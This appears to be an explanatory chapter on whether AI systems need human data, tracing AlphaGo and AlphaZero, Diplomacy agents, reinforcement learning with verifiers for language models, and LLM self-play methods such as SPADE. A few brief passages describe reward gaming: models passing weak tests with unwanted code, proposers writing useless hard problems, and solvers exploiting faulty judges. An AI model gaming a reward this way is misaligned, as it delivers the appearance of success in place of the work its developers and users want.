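The first version of AlphaGo initially learned from databases of human games because, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), Go was too subtle for anyone to write down good rules of thumb. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016. A later version, AlphaGo Master, beat the top-ranked Ke Jie 3–0 in 2017. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* (Gobet and Sala, 2019) reports that Master then lost 89–11 to AlphaGo Zero, which knew only the rules and learned entirely from self-play. The programs differed in other ways too, so the score doesn't measure the effect of the human games, but it does show that a program could become stronger than any person without them.

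AlphaZero extended the method to other games. Silver and colleagues played 100 games against a leading program in each:

| Game | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero after three days of training | 60 | – | 40 |

Stockfish and Elmo ran on different hardware from AlphaZero, so these matches weren't a clean comparison of learning methods. In Go, AlphaZero played an early version of AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind eventually trained for far longer. AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, which may be more informative than the match results. AlphaZero's advantage came from selecting better positions to examine, which it had learned to do from its own games.

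Much of what AlphaZero learned was already familiar to people. During training, it found and frequently played all 12 of the most popular human chess openings. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) showed that its network had learned many human chess concepts, although it had not trained on any human games. These concepts evidently follow from the rules, so self-play can recover them by computation, though learning them from records of human games is quicker.

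### Move 37

The best-known example of machine novelty is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. The move surprised both Lee and the commentators. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022).

AlphaGo chose move 37 because the move scored highly in its search and its estimate of the position, even though a program that only imitated people would almost never have played it. This is good evidence that a system trained partly on human data can depart from that data when it has another way of judging what works.

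Move 37 is weaker evidence that AI systems can produce novelty without human data. The version of AlphaGo that played it had learned from human games which moves were plausible, and that knowledge may have helped it reach the position or search efficiently from there. The move's rarity doesn't prove that it was good. People also singled it out afterwards, so it can't show how often such moves occur.

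### New ideas in AlphaZero's chess

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such ideas systematically. They started with positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero preferred different moves. For each position, they compared AlphaZero's chosen line of play with inferior lines its search had rejected.

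Let $z_t^+$ be the network's internal activity $t$ moves into the chosen line, and $z_t^-$ its activity at the same point in a rejected one. The researchers define a concept as a direction $v$ in this activity along which the chosen line always scores at least as high:

$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v\cdot z_t^+ \ge v\cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for all } t.$$

Minimising $\lVert v\rVert_1$ makes most entries of $v$ zero, which removes irrelevant detail. If the plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

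Most of the resulting directions were useless or already familiar, so the team filtered them twice. They first checked whether each concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions involving the concept, trained it on some examples and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates.

The other filter tested for novelty. The team ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games through the network, and kept a concept only if AlphaZero's positions reproduced its direction more accurately than the grandmasters' positions did. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. In one late layer of the network, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 independent directions and the human games 7,857, a difference of about 5%.

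This test compares games rather than players' knowledge, and a grandmaster may understand an idea that seldom comes up in play. AlphaZero's network also learned from its own games, so it may simply represent them in more detail than human games.

The team then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four grandmasters: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave (Schut et al., 2023 preprint). Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

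| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The overall share of correct answers rose from 25% to 47%. Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a published standard error of 0.12. The counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3 across concepts, so the gain is probably real but much less certain than the published error suggests.

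The study also had no control group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the solutions may have primed the players to look for strange moves in general, although grandmasters routinely do that.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square, while AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move and then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move exposed the enemy king, which made it worthwhile several moves later to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. Players already knew how to provoke a weakness and how to sacrifice a queen, but the combination surprised the grandmaster. In Boden's terms this is combination and exploration, but it was still useful to some of the best players in the world.

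### How human Go changed

If self-play produces ideas that people can use, human play should change once people have access to those ideas. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested this on 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a superhuman program, to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the best available move.

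A game counted as more novel the earlier it reached a sequence of moves that nobody in the database had played before. Both quality and novelty rose sharply after 2016–17, whereas quality had changed little in the previous 66 years.

The regression in the study separates these first new moves from all the others. The table converts its results into percentage points of winning chance, relative to other moves before superhuman AI:

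| | Before superhuman AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| First new move of a game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Professionals' moves that departed from known play used to be 0.6 points worse on average than their other moves, but afterwards they were only 0.1 points worse.

Players seem to have learned something more general from the programs than sequences of moves to memorise. When Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, they found a similar improvement in the remainder. Quality also rose after move 20, by which point 99% of games no longer matched any earlier game, and in replies to moves that KataGo would not have played. The rise in novelty remained when they added 600,000 moves from games between AI programs to the historical record.

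The timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused the change. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of AI's effect on elite players, describes a natural experiment that provides better evidence. Go players in the Korean Army, who had no access to the new software, did not improve significantly, while their peers outside did. The review also cites research in which the gain in move quality levelled off at about two percentage points in under two years.

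Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, finds a much smaller effect on openings. He analysed 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024, focusing on the first two moves. The mix of openings changed sharply in 2018, but the pace of change soon returned to its pre-AlphaGo level. When he mapped games by their first 50 moves, no new clusters appeared. Human professionals had caused a bigger upheaval in the 1930s, when they abandoned openings that had been standard for centuries.

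These findings are compatible because Shin and colleagues count a sequence as new if even one stone is in a different place, while Beheim's method detects only changes in the broad shape of an opening. Superhuman programs appear to have given people many improvements within familiar types of game but few new types.

Brinkmann and colleagues cite an analysis of 300 years of Go in which human moves agreed more and more often with those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. The agreement grew much more slowly before such programs became public, then rose steeply. Since people were already moving in the same direction, Ke Jie went too far when he said after his defeat that computers had shown humans to be "completely wrong".

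### Games that still used human examples

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, did not start from random play. StarCraft players manage an economy and an army in real time and see only part of the map. An agent that clicks at random will rarely build a working army, so it gets little useful feedback, whereas random moves in Go always lead to a finished game with a winner.

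DeepMind began by training AlphaStar to predict the actions in recordings of human games. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* explains that this gave the program a diverse set of strategies reflecting those of human players. DeepMind then used reinforcement learning to train agents to beat a mixture of opponents in an automated league. A varied league is useful because StarCraft strategies can beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and an agent that plays only its latest copy may forget how to beat older ones.

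In January, DeepMind (2019) reported that an agent trained only by imitation beat StarCraft II's built-in "Elite" opponent, which plays at about the level of a mid-ranking human, in 95% of games. By October, after league training, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players, according to DeepMind's announcement (2019). The program became competent by learning from human data and then got near the top through experience, though even the final league started from agents that had imitated people.

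Diplomacy is a harder case for self-play. Seven players move simultaneously and compete for a majority of the 34 supply centres, so they need help from rivals who may later betray them. In the "no-press" version, players can't exchange messages and can signal only through their moves. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained an agent on more than 150,000 human games, then improved it through self-play.

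A later agent, DORA, used no human data and became superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the full game, however, it played poorly with agents other than itself, as Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) note in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. DORA had learned to cooperate with copies of itself, using habits that were of little use with other players.

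### Why cooperation is different

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, there is a best strategy that doesn't depend on who the opponent is. Let $u(\pi,\sigma)$ be the first player's expected result when the players use strategies $\pi$ and $\sigma$, which may include random choices. For any finite game of this kind,

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\sigma} u(\pi,\sigma) = \min_{\sigma}\max_{\pi} u(\pi,\sigma).$$

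The first player has a strategy that guarantees this result against every opponent, human or machine. If self-play gets close to such a strategy, the program doesn't need to have played against people. It won't lose to an unfamiliar style, but it may not exploit people's mistakes fully, because AlphaZero assumes a strong opponent, while human players set traps for weaker ones.

Self-play offers no such guarantee in cooperative games. Two drivers approaching each other, for example, are safe if both keep left or both keep right, and crash otherwise. A program trained against copies of itself might learn to always keep left and score perfectly, then crash in a country where people keep right. More self-play wouldn't reveal the problem, because the rules don't favour either side. The program has to learn the local convention from the people who follow it.

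Games with more than two players cause problems for self-play, even if the total to be won is fixed. In Diplomacy, the other six players can ally against an agent whose signals they misread, so no strategy protects the agent against everything they might do.

Bakhtin and colleagues keep human conventions in the training by penalising play that people would find unlikely. In a simple version, let $Q(a)$ be the expected value of action $a$, and $\tau(a)$ the probability that a model trained on human games gives it. The agent chooses its own probabilities $\pi(a)$ to maximise

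$$\sum_a \pi(a)Q(a) - \lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)},$$

which gives

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}.$$

$\lambda$ sets how closely the agent sticks to human play. With a very large $\lambda$ the agent imitates people, and with a very small one it mostly ignores them. The penalty discourages novel actions but doesn't rule them out. An action that people would take once in 10,000 times has to be better by $\lambda\ln 10{,}000$, or about $9.2\lambda$, before the agent uses it as often as one that people almost always take.

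Bakhtin and colleagues cite earlier work in which such a penalty made an agent substantially stronger than pure imitation did, and the agent predicted human moves at least as well. So the agent got its conventions from human data and improved its play through search. They also mention attempts to build agents that cooperate with people without using human data, so training with sufficiently varied partners might still replace some of that data.

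### Which real tasks resemble these games

AlphaZero had exact rules, a simulator that needed very little compute per move, and an indisputable result for each game. Its opponent was always at its own level, so practice got harder as it improved. Because the games were two-player contests, it needed no information about people. Few tasks outside games offer all of these conditions. The entries below are judgements about typical cases.

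| Task | Exact rules and cheap simulation? | Clear result? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems in a formal language | Yes | Yes, the checker accepts or rejects the proof | An opponent to set problems of the right difficulty |
| Writing software | Usually, since the program can run its own code | Only as far as the tests cover what users want | A complete specification |
| Attacking and defending a copy of a computer network | Yes, within the copy | Usually | Assurance that real networks and their users behave like the copy |
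| Trading shares | Past prices are cheap to replay but don't react to new trades | Yes, profit or loss | Other traders' responses |
| Developing a drug | No | Yes, but only after slow trials | An accurate simulator of the human body |
| Negotiating a contract | No | Often disputed | Knowledge of the other side's customs and aims |

Outside games, formal mathematics is the most game-like field, and AlphaProof adapted AlphaZero's approach to it. Network security best suits self-play in the strict sense, because attacker and defender have opposing goals and each gets harder to beat as the other improves. Writing software has most of the advantages of a game but lacks a reliable score, so a model that learns to pass weak tests may produce code that nobody wants.

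## Whether reinforcement learning takes language models beyond human text

AlphaGo first learned from human games and later played a move that people would almost never have chosen. Language models now go through similar stages. They learn from human text, then practise on problems whose answers a verifier can check. Researchers disagree about whether this practice gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at things it could already do sometimes. If it only adds reliability, the base model still limits what the finished system can do, and raising that limit would take better pre-training data, much of it probably from people.

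### How training with a verifier works

Developers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), repeats three steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one problem.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Training makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

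The size of the adjustment for answer $i$ depends on its advantage, which compares its reward $r_i$ with the group's average $\bar r$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma+\epsilon}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. This training does not require human-written solutions for the model to copy.

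If every answer in a group is wrong, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this happens most often with problems just beyond a model's ability, which are the ones it most needs to learn from. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, about 15% of groups of 16 answers contain at least one correct answer. If it solves the problem once in 100,000 attempts, only about one group in 6,000 does. AlphaZero didn't have this difficulty, because every finished game gave it a result to learn from.

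A model might still learn to solve such a problem by practising on easier ones, if what it learns carries over.

### Telling reliability from new ability

The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a base model solves a problem on 1% of attempts. Its chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts, called pass@256, is about 92%. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate on a single attempt to 50%, pass@256 only rises to almost 100%, because the base model could already solve the problem, just not reliably. Researchers therefore compare models before and after training over many attempts per problem. If the trained model's advantage disappears, training has probably made correct answers more frequent without enabling the model to solve many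 new problems.

Reinforcement learning can lower pass@k by making a model's answers more alike. If a solution that used to appear once in 100 attempts now appears once in 1,000, 256 samples will include it only 23% of the time.

But pass@k is an imperfect measure of ability. Many of these studies use problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would produce the right answer at least once in 256 attempts 23% of the time, so a base model that makes many different guesses can look more capable than it is. A score of zero isn't conclusive either, since a model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 0.3%.

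### The dispute over the base model's limits

The dispute began in April 2025 with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* by Yue, Chen and colleagues. As Cai and colleagues summarise it, reinforcement learning often raised a model's score on a single attempt, but it didn't expand the set of problems the model could solve given many attempts, and sometimes shrank that set. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training mainly helps a model find solutions that its base model could already produce.

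A month later, *ProRL*, by Liu, Diao and colleagues, reported that longer training let models solve some problems that the base model had failed even with extensive sampling. Both findings could be right, since they concern different amounts of training. But Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) explain in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* that such comparisons are hard to interpret, because outsiders usually can't tell whether a trained model's new behaviour was absent from the base model, very rare in its outputs, or present in its pre-training data.

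A base language model gives almost every possible answer at least a tiny probability, so in principle it could produce almost any correct answer. The practical test is whether that answer would appear among as many samples as a developer could afford to generate.

#### Help from a teacher

Cai and colleagues (June 2026) tested five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on AIME problems and on MATH500, a set of 500 mostly easier mathematics problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by half a point, which supports Yue and colleagues.

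They then added outside help in three rounds. In each round, they found problems that the model could barely solve, or couldn't solve, in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 of them, and then applied reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 ended up 9.8 points above that of the base models. Across the five models, 226 of the 538 test problems that the base models had failed became solvable. But 38 problems that the base models had solved were no longer solved within 256 attempts, so the number of unsolved problems fell only to 350.

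This shows that a few worked solutions can get reinforcement learning started on harder problems, but not that it can find such solutions alone, because the teacher supplied them. The base models' scores also look oddly low. Qwen3-8B solved only 12.2% of the AIME 2025 problems in 256 attempts, whereas *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports 67.1% on a single attempt for a model of the same name with its reasoning mode switched on. Some of the improvement may therefore come from recovering ability that the test conditions had suppressed.

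#### A model whose training data is fully known

In July, Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided the uncertainty about pre-training data by creating their own data. They invented a language of 20 symbols, each of which can expand into one or more strings. For example, "b" might expand into "dff", and "dff" can contract back into "b". They trained a small model on random chains of single expansions and contractions, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reducing a long string to the right symbol within 256 tokens. The reward depended only on the format and the final symbol, so the model got no guidance on the intermediate steps.

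The harder problems needed more single steps than would fit in 256 tokens, so the model had to combine steps. For example, if "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a", "bae" can go straight to "a". The base model failed all 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning on only easier problems, the model could solve problems from these groups within 16 attempts.

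The combined steps began to increase only around training iteration 5,000 and overtook single steps around iteration 12,500, so a short experiment would have missed most of the change. This fits ProRL's finding about longer training.

In the same experiment, the combined steps appeared reliably only if pre-training had included several contractions in a row. A control model that saw about as many contractions, but fewer in succession, did much worse. Training the model to imitate its own successful answers worked less well than GRPO. The model improved faster at first but then levelled off, because it also copied invalid steps in those answers. GRPO discourages steps that appear more often in failures than in successes.

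Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, a model pre-trained on ordinary data, by having it simplify logic circuits. Before reinforcement learning, the model rarely succeeded on circuits too long for step-by-step solutions, even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 57 of 160 within 16 attempts. It also correctly applied one shortcut, replacing "X or (Y xor Y)" with "X", in seven of nine circuits, though training had never demonstrated or required it.

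These results are good evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning can only increase how often a model produces complete solutions that the base model could already produce. But the new procedures are compressed versions of steps the model could already perform, and the problems were hard mainly because answer length was limited. With room for longer answers, the starting model might have solved many of them one step at a time.

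#### Changing one token in 25

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues examined which of a model's choices account for the improvement from reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on mathematics problems and tested it on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. They also built a hybrid that writes with the base model but uses the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differ, which happens at about 4% of positions. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

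| Model | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, hybrid | 19.0 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.8 | 38.6 | 50.2 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 28.3 | 50.1 | 57.4 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, hybrid | 27.2 | 51.7 | 58.3 | 72.5 |

With 256 attempts, the base models caught up with the trained ones, as Yue and colleagues had found. On a single attempt, the smaller hybrid recovered about 90% of the gain from training, so a few choices account for most of it. Making the base model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% of the gain alone. The trained model often writes "Wait" before it checks its work. But forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed points reduced its accuracy from 10% to 4.5%, so reinforcement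 learning seems to have taught the model when checking helps.

Making the base model's likeliest answers more frequent doesn't fully explain the gains from reinforcement learning, at least for answers of up to 8,192 tokens. If it did, a sampling method that favours likely answers should work about as well. Zhang and colleagues tested such a method, which recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain on MATH-500, depending on the model, and gave no consistent improvement on AIME.

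At 256 attempts, the smaller hybrid led the trained model by about 6 points (95% interval 0.8 to 11). Its lead over the base model was almost as large but could be due to chance. The result shows that pass@256 can understate what training added, because the trained model had also become repetitive. Its 16 answers to a problem began in about three different ways on average, compared with almost 16 for the base model. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that reinforcement learning created solutions unavailable to the base model.

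#### What the studies imply for larger models

Together, the studies suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning on competition mathematics mostly improves reliability, while long training on problems that require combining known steps can build new procedures. But greater reliability alone can make new tasks possible. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 82% of the time. On a 200-step task, the 90% model would almost never succeed, even with thousands of attempts.

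The models in these three studies have at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest commercial systems, which probably also get much more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's reported 18 months of progress from a single base model suggests that post-training can add a great deal at that scale. However, outsiders can't sample from that base model to check how much of the progress came from greater reliability rather than new abilities.

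### Models that set their own problems

A verifier can grade any number of attempts, but a model stops learning once it has mastered the available problems. Developers can buy new training environments or have models write new problems. In self-play between language models, a proposer writes problems and a solver tries to answer them.

*Absolute Zero*, by Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), uses the same model to propose problems and to solve them. According to *Absolute Zero Reasoner*, a set of notes on the paper, there are three kinds of programming task: predicting a program's output, finding an input that would produce a given output, and writing a program that fits examples. Running the code shows whether the solver is right. The proposer gets a higher reward for problems of suitable difficulty, according to Notes by Lex's *Absolute Zero*. *R-Zero*, by Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), instead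 trains two separate models that start as copies of one base model.

The early gains often don't last. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) notes that R-Zero's performance peaked early and then declined, and that Absolute Zero's proposer tended to write trivial programs that returned their input unchanged. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a related method, in which a model treats its own selected answers as correct. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 45.3 to 50.6 on mathematics tests in three rounds, but later rounds added little or made it worse.

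Part of the explanation is that this kind of self-play differs from chess. Liu and Qi point out in their conference slides that it is closer to an automatic curriculum and is not a zero-sum game. A chess program has to find better moves to beat a stronger opponent, but a proposer can earn a high reward with any problem that the solver sometimes fails, even if solving it teaches nothing useful.

### Why self-play stalls

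#### Difficult but useless problems

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied this failure in Lean, a formal language in which software can check proofs. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model 3,323 mathematics problems and had it attempt each one eight times per round. For each problem the model hadn't solved, a second copy, the proposer, wrote an easier, related one. A third copy, the guide, scored these new problems for relevance and clarity.

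If $s$ is the share of attempts that solve a new problem and $g$ is the guide's score, the proposer's reward is

$$R = (1-s)\,g,$$

except that problems with $s=0$, and the easiest 30% in each round, earn nothing. This favours problems that are hard for the solver but possible.

When Bailey and colleagues removed the guide, the proposer eventually wrote mostly long conclusions of the form "A or B or C". More than 80% of its problems had this form, compared with under 10% of the original ones. The solver got more problems to practise on but solved fewer of the targets. When the proposer didn't see the target problems either, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

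The full method kept improving for 200 rounds. Bailey and colleagues estimate that it would eventually solve 67.1% of the targets, compared with 65.5% without the guide. They treat differences below 1.1 points cautiously, but this difference is 1.6 points, so the guide probably has a small benefit. The full method's estimated limit is 7% higher than that of reinforcement learning alone.

The 7-billion-parameter model also eventually solved more problems than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family. The comparison favors the smaller model, which had trained on those problems and made about 1,600 attempts at each, while the larger model made four. The experiment is better evidence that self-play can run for a long time without collapsing than that it makes a model better at mathematics in general.

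A solver that becomes too consistent can also stop the process. With a different training method, the solver's attempts at a given problem became nearly all correct or nearly all wrong. The proposer then received almost no reward, so it couldn't learn, and self-play did no better than reinforcement learning alone.

#### Repetition

*SPADE*, the August 2026 paper that also reported Qwen3-8B's AIME score, has one model write whole training environments as Python programs and then learn to act in them. Many are games with several turns, hidden information and their own scoring rules. The model also writes a hint for each environment, and its reward for designing the environment depends partly on how much the hint helps. For example, if the average score rises from 0.30 without the hint to 0.65 with it, the difference of 0.35 suggests that the environment is difficult but learnable. The design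 reward is also higher when the model, acting as the solver, wins roughly half the time.

In each round, the designer sees passages from a collection of 15,000 mathematics and science documents and some of its earlier environments. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested what each part contributed to a 30-billion-parameter model. The table shows the model's average score on eight tests of mathematics, science, programming and puzzles.

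| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 50.2 |
| Full method | 58.3 |
| Without the documents | 53.5 |
| Without the memory of earlier environments | 53.2 |
| Without the memory or any training of the designer | 40.5 |
| Fixed environments written by GPT-5.5, a stronger model | 53.0 |
| Fixed set of environments engineered by people | 53.0 |

Without the documents, the designer kept repeating itself and once wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row. A diversity score, roughly the share of environments that are effectively different, was 0.68 with the documents and 0.04 without them. The versions that lacked either the documents or the memory performed best around step 111 of training and then got worse, while the full method still performed well near the end of its 400 steps.

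The researchers picked each version's best point in training by its score on these same tests, so the figures are probably a little high. Most of the improvement came from puzzle-like tasks, while scores on the two AIME tests rose by only about one point each.

*SPADE* recounts a 2026 post in which the AI researcher Hamish Ivison reached a similar conclusion about diversity. A proposer without outside text settled on a handful of near-identical programs. Rewarding it for variety worked only until it learned to earn the reward without writing really different problems. Giving it documents from an external collection worked the longest.

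Surface variety may not be enough. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes a "diversity illusion", in which problems look different but exercise the same few skills. For example, a thousand word problems about trains, apples and bank accounts could all require only solving a linear equation.

Yu and colleagues measured how much a starting set of examples increases the variety of requests a model writes. Without examples, 1,000 requests from GPT-5.5 amounted to about 11 distinct kinds by one measure, and those from DeepSeek-V4 to 12. Prompting with a full set of 175 example instructions raised the figure to 29, compared with 20 for the example set itself. A small set of examples can therefore lead a model to write requests that are more varied than the examples, though this measure doesn't show whether the extra requests were worth training on.

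#### Weak checking

Running a program or checking a Lean proof gives a dependable result, but no such check exists for essays or advice. Liu, Qi and colleagues say that methods without a fixed verifier mostly rely on how consistent or confident the model's answers are. Such methods would reward a model for making the same mistake every time.

Yu and colleagues tested nine models as judges on 150 examples designed to mislead them through an answer's length, formatting or tone. The judges' accuracy ranged from 36% to 54% without a grading rubric and from 64% to 84% with one. Even with a rubric, such judges would still give many wrong rewards in training, and a solver would have many chances to exploit them over a long run.

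### The learnable-information condition

Liu, Qi and colleagues propose a general condition for lasting improvement: each round must produce more information that the model can actually learn. Let $X$ be the data from one round. A learner with limited memory and computing time looks for the program $P$ that gives the shortest total description of the data:

$$P^*=\arg\min_P\left\{|P|+\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}.$$

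The length of the best program, $|P^*|$, measures the reusable structure that the learner can extract. The remaining term measures what the learner still can't predict. Trivial problems score low on both. Problems that are far too hard have little structure the learner can use and a lot that looks random, like the static in Hughes and colleagues' television example. Useful problems are between these extremes, and they have to change as the model improves.

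They suggest three ways to meet the condition. Improvements in the solver should carry over to the proposer and the verifier, so that the problems and the checking keep up with the solver. The model should get more parameters or more time to think as the data becomes richer. The system should also seek outside information, because a model that relies only on its own weights or a fixed dataset eventually runs out of new things to learn.

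*SPADE*'s results support the last suggestion, and its designer improves along with its solver, which fits the first. But developers can't use the condition to predict which problems will be useful. The condition is also hard to test because learnable information depends on the learner. The same set of problems could help one model but be too easy or too hard for another.

### What stays human in "zero data" methods

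"Zero data" means only that people don't write the problems or solutions used in self-play. Absolute Zero still begins with a model pre-trained largely on human text, uses task types that researchers chose, and checks answers with a programming language that people designed. Poesia and colleagues (2024) relied less on human data by having an agent build up mathematics from axioms, but most work with language models starts from a pre-trained model.

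| Method | Base model | Task format | Verifier | Other material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | Three kinds of programming task | Running the code | – |
| Self-guided self-play in Lean | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | Formal theorems related to 3,323 existing problems | Lean | Instructions for the guide, which the researchers revised after reading its problems |
| SPADE | Qwen3 models with 4 to 30 billion parameters | Python environments in categories that the researchers chose | Scoring code that the model writes itself | 15,000 documents and automatic checks that the code runs |

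SPADE automates more of the process than the other two methods because the model writes the scoring rules as well as the tasks. However, a scoring program can run without errors and still reward the wrong thing.

Almost everything in the table already exists, and developers can use it repeatedly. These methods therefore depend heavily on past human data but need little new data, at least in fields where software can check the answers. SPADE's gain fell by more than half without the documents, but a developer could keep using the same 15,000 documents even if people stopped writing.

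SPADE's comparison of generated environments with human-engineered ones may be the result that matters most for future demand. The generated environments did 5.3 points better with the documents and about equally well without them. If that holds for larger models and more practical tasks, developers will have less reason to pay people for environments that software can check, though they would still need people where no reliable check exists.

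## Where AI discoveries in mathematics and science come from

The proof checker Lean, used to grade the self-play experiments of Bailey and colleagues, has also verified machine-written proofs of statements that no person had managed to prove. These proofs are probably the clearest cases of novelty from AI systems so far. But the systems needed human mathematics to learn from, and in most cases a person chose the question. Outside formal proof, people also had to check the answer.

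### AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve

DeepMind's AlphaProof learned more from human questions than from human answers. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe its training in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*:

1. The team pre-trained a network on code and mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, a library of mathematics that people have written in Lean.
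2. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, often in several versions, which produced some 80 million formal statements.
3. AlphaProof looked for a proof or a disproof of each statement. A tree search like AlphaZero's chose the steps, and Lean checked them.
4. Training made the steps in successful proofs more likely, and the improved network then tried more of the statements.

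Mistranslated theorems can still be useful for training. If the translator drops a condition and makes a theorem false, AlphaProof can practice by disproving it. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trained on many variants of the problem it was trying to solve.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*, 2025). People translated the questions into Lean by hand, and the system took up to three days on a problem. The contest's organizers already had solutions, so in Boden's terms the proofs were new to AlphaProof but not in history.

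AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, has produced results that no one had found before. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. A person supplies a starting program and a function that scores its output. Google's Gemini models propose changes to the code, and the system runs each new version and includes those that score well in later prompts as examples. The models' weights don't change during this process.

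Its best-known result is about multiplying two 4×4 grids of numbers, called matrices. The school method needs 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice handles the 4×4 case with $7^2 = 49$. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 when the entries are complex numbers. Because the method also works on blocks of a larger matrix, the cost of multiplying two $n\times n$ matrices this way grows as

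$$n^{\log_4 48} \approx n^{2.79} \quad\text{instead of}\quad n^{\log_2 7} \approx n^{2.81}.$$

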